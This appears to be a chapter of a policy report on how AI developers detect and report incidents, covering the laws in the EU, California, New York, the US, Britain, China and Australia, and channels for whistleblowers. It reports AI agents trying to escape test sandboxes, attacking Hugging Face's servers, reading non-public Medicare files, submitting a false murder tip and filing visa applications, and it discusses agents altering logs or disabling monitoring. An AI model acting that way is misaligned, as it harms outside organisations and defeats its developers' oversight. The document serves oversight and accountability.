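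The count includes failed attempts, and Mills's sources said that most of the incidents were not known to have caused any real-world harm. Some came from tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its *sandbox*, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, 700,000 runs would produce 10,500 attempts. The sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands or more.

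The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which could be recorded as one incident or as hundreds. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Both 80 and tens of thousands could be right, because they are counts of different things.

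Mills's sources also expected the larger figure to grow as the investigations went on, and a developer that reports no incidents may not have searched for any. An official who receives such a total should ask how many runs the company examined, how many of the events came from stress tests, how many attempts succeeded and how many reached a system outside the company. Suppose a company has 20,000 flagged events, of which 14,000 come from stress tests. If 95% of the remaining 6,000 are failed attempts, 300 are left to investigate as possible intrusions.

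Anthropic also searched in order of severity. It looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had disclosed in the summer, found none, and then turned to milder cases. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means the developer reaches the milder cases last, and an event that seems mild to the developer may not seem mild to the organisation it affected.

### Lawyers, and the choice of recipient

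The legal assessment starts with whether the company has a duty to report. Most of the events in Mills's count probably do not have to be reported under California's SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the fourth, deception of the developer, does not count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

Legal review can stop a company from exposing a customer's data or another organisation's security hole. It can also encourage the company to stay silent, because anything it admits may be used in a lawsuit. OpenAI responded to California's suit by citing its "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, and complained of being singled out for a problem that every major developer had found. After reading that, a lawyer at another company might advise publishing less, although concealment would look much worse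 in court if it were later discovered.

If the lawyers find no duty, the decision becomes voluntary. The company can combine any of the last three options below.

| Whom to tell | What speaks for it | What typically drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The event may be a false alarm or harmless | Any chance for others to repair the damage or learn from it |
| The affected party | It can close the hole and check its own records | The pattern across several victims |
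| A regulator or government | It can compare companies and demand more | Events that fit no legal definition |
| The public | Outsiders can check the company's account | Names, and details that would help an attacker |

### A false murder tip and 20 visa applications

On 18 July 2026 a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The site's spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators.

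Staff classifying an event like this must decide what went wrong. Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in yapay zeka modeli sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a model that disobeyed its instructions. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, and did not mention submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank. If that account is right, the test's designers were at least partly at fault. Anthropic believes Claude was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone.

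In the other case, an Anthropic test model sent 19 visa applications in August and one in May through a public form on the US State Department's website. The department processed none of them, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Anthropic has described an unreleased model that submitted a real government form because the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. That sounds like the visa case, but Anthropic did not name the agency.

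Anthropic's own account dates the start of its review to July. More exact dates come from the authorities it told. Philadelphia police said that the company discovered the tip on 28 September, informed them on 7 October and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. PJ Media reports that Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications on 8 October. The following day the company briefed the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit. The unit said that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, as Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, reports. (It also told AI companies that such notification was compulsory.)

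Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip and nine more to tell the police. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", but most of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the incident after detecting it. In the visa case, more than four months passed between the May application and the call to the State Department. PJ Media dates the other 19 applications to August 2025, which would make their delay more than 13 months, but UA.News gives no year.

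A developer that waits to establish how serious an event is may be waiting for facts that only the affected party has. Only the police could see that the tip was already in a spam folder, a fact that may make the nine days seem harmless. Until Anthropic asked them, it could not know whether detectives were looking for an imaginary suspect. Similarly, only the State Department could check whether an official had started work on the applications. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it could not have been confident of that without information from the agencies.

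Anthropic's report did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems. The police issued their own statement the same day, and a State Department official disclosed the number of visa applications. Readers had to combine the three accounts to learn what had happened.

### The account that OpenAI did not refer to the police

Reporting a customer to the police is a harder decision than admitting a model's mistake. Before a mass shooting at a school in British Columbia, OpenAI had not referred the shooter's account to the police. The province has sued, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, but the claim has not been tested in court. The outcome will probably depend largely on what OpenAI's staff had seen, whether any of them wanted to call the police, and how serious a danger had to be before the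 company would refer an account.

Any company that scans conversations needs such a threshold, because so few of its users are attackers. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else, produces nine real warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Forwarding them all would send the police after more than 1,100 harmless people for every attacker detected.

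Human review greatly improves the odds. If reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users and mistakenly clear one of the nine attackers, the police receive 108 names, eight of them real attackers. This raises *p* in the forwarding rule from the Medicare case from about 0.1% to 7%. The numbers are invented, but they show why both the threshold and the quality of the review matter. When several lives could be lost, 7% seems ample reason to call the police, even though most of the people they visit will be harmless. At 0.1% the case for calling is much less clear, since a police visit can go badly and people may stop confiding in a service that reports them. The reviewers have also cleared one real attacker, and people will scrutinize that decision after an attack.

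More work on the logs will usually show whether an intrusion happened, but a threat concerns the future, so waiting may settle the question only when it is too late. Closing the account without reporting the threat stops the company from seeing what the user does next and alerts nobody who could intervene.

### Waiting or telling early

Altman admitted in September that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, he said the company was balancing transparency against the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" and to work with the organisations affected. A company in this position has good reasons to wait: the facts are incomplete, the alarm may be false, publication may help attackers, and the logs may contain private data.

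The last two are mostly reasons not to publish yet. A developer can still privately tell a website's owner when the visit happened and which pages were involved, without showing attackers where the vulnerability is or sharing anyone's conversation.

The risk of false alarms is a better argument for waiting before reporting. If a developer forwarded every flagged event, recipients would soon ignore its messages, much as hoaxes had made the Services Australia inbox easy to neglect. But the developer can avoid false alarms by first checking that its model did reach the outside system, which usually takes far less work than finding out why.

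An early notice may well contain errors because the facts are incomplete, but OpenAI's email about Medicare also contained errors after a month of checking. Early notice lets the system's owner fix the vulnerability and save access records that it would otherwise routinely delete. The developer should probably tell the affected party as soon as it has confirmed contact, mark clearly what it does not yet know, and publish later. The case for early notice is weaker for a suspicious conversation, where a false alarm harms a user who may have done nothing wrong.

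### What the developers now promise

Mother Jones notes that OpenAI promised on 16 September to investigate and report misalignment. At the Australian hearing in October, the company promised to notify those affected immediately. Anthropic already publishes a *system card* with each new model, describing the model's behaviour and testing, and a risk report every three to six months. It now plans to publish separate reports on unintended behaviour more often, and according to Cumhuriyet it intends to report new cases as they emerge. Anthropic has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations, which should reduce the number of such incidents.

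Both companies promise to report what their models do. In a report quoted by WDBO, Anthropic accepted a "responsibility to disclose" misuse by customers. That report covered cases found between December 2025 and August 2026, so the public learned of the earliest ones many months after they were found. For problems that outsiders notice first, Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list a public form for reporting security weaknesses, rewards for people who find them, and an email address for other safety concerns.

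None of these promises binds the companies as a law would, and "immediate" is hard to check unless a company says when it starts counting. It could count from the first automatic alert, from when a person reads that alert, or from the end of an investigation. In OpenAI's training run of 20 September, a person read the alert three minutes after it was issued. The false tip in Philadelphia was first noticed by a person after 72 days, so even counting from then would leave out that delay. A developer could instead publish the dates when each event happened, when it found the event, and when it told those affected, so that outsiders could see how long each step took.

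## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

A developer has a legal duty to report an incident only if the event fits a statutory definition and the statute covers that developer. These are the main duties that legislatures have enacted specifically for AI:

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider of the system | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other harm | Set by each member state | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system |
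| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of the model | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
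| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), it also takes effect at the start of 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and uses essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California and New York.

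OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach after finding it. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have brought the report forward by at least 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by at least 14. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, or necessarily have led OpenAI to inform Australia, because each law mainly requires reports to authorities in its own jurisdiction.

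The fines vary more than the deadlines. California's maximum of $1 million is less than OpenAI was spending every two days to search its logs. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, an EU fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million. If the company thought it had a 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine for not reporting an incident would be $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU.

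### Europe's two duties

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, which are mainly AI built into regulated products and AI intended for eight sensitive areas, such as education and the administration of justice. A provider gets less time to report a disruption of critical infrastructure than a death, probably because a disruption may still be spreading when the report arrives. Within the deadline, a provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or is reasonably likely to have caused it.

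Providers do not yet have to do any of this in practice. The EU's 2026 "Omnibus", a law that simplified parts of the AI Act, also delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt write in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not automatically high-risk, because the category depends on intended use. An agent sold for general office work could therefore fall outside Article 73 even if it deleted a hospital's records.

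Article 55 matters more to frontier developers, and it already applies. It covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, the Act's category for the most capable models. The EU presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

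The AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign it agree to report disruption to critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no category for cybersecurity breaches.

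### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The text of California's law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of event.

1. *Stolen or altered weights that lead to injury.* Weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, so anyone who copies them has the model. This clause applies if someone gains access to the weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer has nothing to report under this clause.

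2. *Harm from a catastrophic risk.* This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in share prices is not property damage. The most natural reading is that the harm itself must reach this scale before the developer has to report it.

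3. *Loss of control that causes injury.* Any bodily injury is enough. If a frontier model were running the warehouse robot from the start of this account and its developer had lost control of it, a broken wrist would count. The law does not define "loss of control", however, and an ordinary malfunction may not qualify.

4. *Deception of the developer.* Nobody has to be hurt. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Fooling a website's owner is not enough.

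SB 53's 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it covers less than it seems to. Suppose a model has escaped its developer's control and is tampering with a city's water supply, but nobody has drunk the water yet. The danger is imminent, but unless the model also deceived its developer, SB 53 does not require a report until there is actual harm.

SB 53's reporting duty applies to every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. But only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined, so a developer with less revenue must report incidents but faces no penalty under the law if it doesn't. For smaller models, the law only encourages reports.

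Matias and Zhang (2026) worry about that threshold in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, no frontier developer might be involved, and the criminal would not report it. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that also covers publicly available models.

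An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, instead tied safety incidents to thresholds for critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Sharing California's definition saves companies from classifying each event twice, but an event outside that definition is likely to be missed in New York and Illinois too. A developer covered by all three laws will effectively have to report incidents within 72 hours.

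### Two break-ins, classified

In the first example, an agent attacks another company's servers and injures nobody, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In the second, an agent reads non-public files on a government website, as in the Medicare case. The second example assumes that the website belongs to an EU country, so that both tests can apply.

| Clause | Attack on a company's servers | Reading government files |
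|---|---|---|
| California: weights | No, nobody is injured | No |
| California: catastrophic risk | Only with damage above $1 billion | No |
| California: loss of control | No, nobody is injured | No |
| California: deception | Possibly | Possibly |
| EU: death or serious harm to health | No | No |
| EU: critical infrastructure | Only if the servers are critical and the disruption is serious and irreversible | No, the service keeps running |
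| EU: fundamental rights | If personal data is exposed | If the files contain personal data |
| EU: property or environment | If the damage is serious | No |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | Depends on what the agent could reach |

California's catastrophic-risk clause covers cyberattacks carried out without human oversight, but the Hugging Face attack was far too small to meet its threshold. Only the deception clause could still apply. An agent engages in deception if it alters its logs or misreports its activity to the monitoring system, but not necessarily if it only finds a flaw in its sandbox and escapes.

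The exception for tests "designed to elicit this behavior" complicates this further. If staff test an agent's hacking skills and the agent hides its actions from them, the exception probably doesn't apply, since the test was meant to elicit hacking, not concealment. The episode would still be reportable only if it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.

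California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Fischer and Presta think that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition by the end of November.

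In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed that the law require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address the weeks or months in which nobody notices a break-in, but it would not by itself require developers to report the break-ins they find.

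It is less clear whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Fischer and Presta note that the Act's definition arguably excludes it, and that the Commission guidance that does count cybersecurity breaches is not binding. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office anyway. The AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so it evidently considers the matter within its powers.

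OpenAI could also argue that a closed test of an unreleased model falls outside the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the AI Office might reply that an agent attacking a live website is no longer in a closed test. GovAI recommends that reporting laws expressly cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would settle the question. SB 53 is clearer here, since its reporting form must include a question about whether an incident came from internal use.

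For the government files, the result of the EU test depends largely on what they contain. If they hold only aggregate spending figures, no fundamental right is at stake. If one folder lists patients by name, exposing it may breach data protection law, and the fundamental-rights clause could apply even though the agent behaved the same way. In California the contents make no difference, because reading a medical record does not cause bodily injury.

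As with the false murder tip, the affected agency may be the only party that can supply the missing facts. But neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires the developer to ask the agency what was in the files, or even to tell it about the break-in. The developer can therefore conclude from incomplete logs that it has nothing to report.

SB 53 makes developers responsible for reporting critical safety incidents "pertaining to" their models, even when someone else is running them. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public almost two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. If such a test produced a reportable incident, Google would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it, but SB 53 does not require the laboratory to tell Google about it.

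### Near misses

The deception clause is the only part of these laws that clearly requires a report before any harm occurs. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a near miss can lead a company to update the risk report it gives the AI Office, but only if the company judges that the event materially changes its assessment of the model's risks. A company that is confident in its safeguards may see a near miss as proof that they work and not report it.

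In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied laws, guidance and strategies in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. They recorded missing rules as carefully as existing ones, and found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no route for escalating a case because the harm would be irreversible. Gomez and colleagues had already found the same three gaps when they compared California with the EU.

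Adding "or near miss" to existing rules would achieve little in most of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Reporting duties mostly came from older rules for particular industries, and applied to the organisations that use AI, not to those that build the models. The study is a working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, and it does not cover the United States or China.

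The case for making developers report near misses starts with GovAI's observation that the public learned of recent ones from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that had been attacked and the developers' own announcements. The investigations at Hugging Face produced concrete lessons for making AI systems safer, although the attack fell below California's reporting threshold. A legislature that requires reports only after people have died misses such lessons.

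Near misses also seem common enough to be worth collecting. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described nineteen cases, all from ten evaluation runs, in which agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An opinion piece in Independent Australia argues for a public register because legislators hear about AI's promise and its worst disasters, and near misses would show them what lies in between.

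There are good arguments against requiring near-miss reports. The most practical is that too many minor reports could make the serious ones harder to notice. Near misses are also hard to define, because almost any error by a capable agent could have caused harm under some circumstances.

A duty to report could also discourage developers from looking for incidents, because the company that searches its logs most thoroughly will report the most near misses and look the most dangerous. Companies that fear lawsuits will also report as little as they can, a problem that NASA's voluntary aviation reporting system largely avoids.

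Aviation also has mandatory near-miss reporting. EU law obliges pilots, airlines and others to report many events that endangered an aircraft without damaging it, generally within 72 hours, and limits how authorities and employers may use the reports against the people who made them. GovAI suggests a trial of similar legal protections, called *safe harbours*, for AI companies that report early and candidly. In the forwarding rule, a safe harbour lowers *c*, the cost of telling, whereas a fine raises the cost of silence.

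A narrow reporting duty seems easier to defend than a broad one. Legislators could require a report whenever a model takes an unauthorised action on a system outside the developer's control. This would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the visa applications. It would exclude failed attempts to leave a sandbox, which probably make up much of the "tens of thousands". Developers could report those attempts as totals. In California they would not need a new channel, because SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

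The main weakness of this narrow duty is that it would miss some revealing behaviour inside the company, such as an agent quietly disabling its own monitoring. The deception clause covers some of this behaviour, but only if the developer accepts that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Dropping that condition would require developers to report more of these cases, along with many trivial ones.

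### What "not optional" means in Washington

The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September 2026 described older rules that might apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information.

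Neither the stock-market rule nor the breach laws fit an agent that breaks into somebody else's system. The stock-market rule concerns incidents that endanger the listed company's own systems or data, so it would more naturally apply to the victim. Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing only in October 2026. The breach laws would not apply to an agent that read only spending statistics. The Federal Trade Commission can punish a company for misleading consumers about safety, but a company that makes no safety claims may fall outside that power.

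On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report on the visa applications and the false murder tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full statement and noted that it did not explain how the government would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be.

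The statement calls for far broader reporting than any of the statutes. It sets no threshold of injury or damage, and the Force also told Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public, which SB 53 does not require. But the statement doesn't define an incident, give a deadline in days or name an office to receive the reports.

The statement also very likely has no legal force of its own. A federal agency can fine a company for failing to report only if Congress has given it that power, and Congress has not passed a general reporting law for AI. The Force referred to a memorandum of understanding with the frontier developers, apparently the White House Accord that six companies had signed on 29 September. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the accord as one page of voluntary commitments to safety controls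 and audits. An article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, points out that the accord does not mention notifying regulators or set deadlines for reports, and that the Force is not a regulator.

Officials' later actions suggest that the statement of 9 October did not create a duty to report. In mid-October the Force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 17 October the head of the Force, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason why it was still only considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on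 the Beat’* (2026). The Force has until 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October, to make its recommendations.

The Force could still try to punish failures to report under other laws. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said it would work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the stock-market regulator to apply existing criminal and civil law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts consider this difficult because product liability and hacking laws were not written for AI models. The federal hacking statute, for example, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who that person is when an AI agent acts on its own.

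By November the Force had turned from threats to incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, says the Force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would be more willing to report them. This is close to the safe harbour that GovAI recommends, but without a duty to report. A company can therefore still choose not to report, although one that wants government contracts or goodwill in Washington has strong reasons to do so.

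The state laws still impose the only binding AI-specific duties in the country, and they may not last. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order discouraged states from regulating AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if that standard is about as strict. The White House statement would probably not qualify, because it contains no definition or deadline to compare.

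### Britain, China and Australia

The United Kingdom has no general duty to report AI incidents either. A company whose AI agent exposes personal data may have to notify the data protection regulator, usually within 72 hours, and some industries have their own rules. In 2024 a think tank warned that the government department responsible for AI lacked a central, up-to-date picture of incidents, and that the reports some regulators collected would probably miss new kinds of harm from frontier models. Its first recommendation, which UKAuthority's *thinktank advocates reporting system for ai incidents* describes as "low hanging fruit", was that the government record failures in its own use of AI. A developer that finds a problem in its model has no general duty to tell the AI Security Institute, though the institute may find the problem in its own tests.

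China has had compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI since before July 2025, and its government has much more power over technology companies. But according to Delo, the internet regulator, the planning commission and several ministries share oversight, and some of these bodies lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes that cannot demand a company's logs. A report may therefore reach an official who has authority over the company but lacks the expertise to assess the incident, and the outside experts who could assess it have no right to see the report.

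Australia is still deciding what to require. After the Medicare breach, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian. One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to notify the authorities, within a fixed time, of cyber incidents involving autonomous agents and of improper behaviour by models. Improper behaviour could include events that harm nobody. The government also plans a new AI safety regulator and will examine a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such an offence might make companies more careful, but it would also give them a new reason not to report near misses unless the reporting law protects those who report them.

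## Reports from employees, victims, journalists and researchers

Under each of the reporting laws, a developer must first decide that an event meets the definition of a reportable incident. Other people can inform the authorities without waiting for that decision. Employees can write to officials, users can sue, researchers can publish flaws and journalists can obtain documents.

### What employees can see

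Employees can see failures that leave no trace outside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside a company attracts none of the user complaints, research and press coverage that a public product does. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies. He said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, that one frontier developer's monitoring had been down for three to four weeks after a major release. He did not name the company, so his claim is hard to check, but only an insider could have noticed such a gap.

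The best evidence on what happens to people who speak up comes from other industries. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80% of the final reports went to someone outside it. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases, and four people received death threats.

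These percentages don't measure the risk to an AI employee. The lists leave out people whose managers quietly fixed the problem, which makes retaliation look more common than it is, and people who lost their jobs without anyone hearing about it, which makes it look less common. At least 67% of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. That is fairly quick for a fraud that lasts three years, but it could be too late for AI because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

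### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign *non-disparagement* terms, which forbade them to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that the terms would have barred even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. That sum is *c*, the cost of telling, in the forwarding rule from the Medicare case.

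OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may endanger people without breaking any law.

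In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before contacting a regulator. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from doing so, and that it published its whistleblowing policy in October. Concerns raised under that policy went through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's.

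The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies on whether their policies state that confidentiality agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, and five scored zero. None of the eight received any points for monitoring retaliation in the year after an investigation ends.

### Reporting a danger under SB 53

California's SB 53 answers part of the complaint in the open letter. A report under the law goes through these steps:

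1. *The employer tells staff their rights.* Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that it must post notices at work, inform new hires and remote staff, and send a written notice every year that employees acknowledge.
2. *The employee checks that the law covers her.* SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies. A salesperson who happens to see an alarming message may not, and a contractor does not.
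3. *She checks that the danger qualifies.* According to the summary of the bill on CalMatters, the company's activities must present a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or the company must have violated the law itself.
4. *She chooses a route.* Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company then owes the employee monthly updates, and its officers and directors receive summaries every quarter. She can also go outside, to the state attorney general or a federal authority, as Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* sets out.
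5. *If the company punishes her, she can sue.* A court can make the company pay her lawyers if she wins.

An employee can report more than the company has to. For example, she can report a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody yet if she believes it creates a catastrophic danger. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who sees her company ignore its framework can report a violation of the law. This narrows the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described.

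The Medicare breach shows how much SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out. Suppose that in August 2026 a member of OpenAI's security team had wanted to tell the California attorney general that Australia still did not know about the breach. SB 53 would probably not have protected that employee unless the delay broke a promise in OpenAI's published framework. Reading files on a health statistics website does not threaten to kill 50 people, and SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to inform Australia. The law's list of recipients for protected disclosures also omits journalists and state legislators, although other laws may protect some disclosures to them.

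LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a draft of the California report, argued that properly handling the information in a whistleblower's report may matter even more than protecting the person who sends it, and proposed a dedicated hotline or office. It added that this would also benefit companies by making trade secrets less likely to leak. The Information reports, however, that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

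Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower provisions in New York's RAISE Act.

### The European channel and the federal bill

The EU's AI Office opened its own channel for insiders in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems the office supervises. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. The office's staff can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who they are.

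AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) states that three staff members receive all the channel's reports. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and to give feedback within three months, or six at most. AIWI advised on drafting the channel's policies, so its praise of the channel is not wholly independent, but it concedes that the office has yet to prove it can enforce the rules.

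The EU channel is open to many more people than SB 53, including contractors and suppliers, and unlike SB 53 it has no threshold of 50 deaths. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered reports about the AI Act, but according to AIWI it protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the secure inbox, but she must rely on the AI Office to keep her identity secret. If her information shows that the company misled its investors, she may also qualify for protection from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

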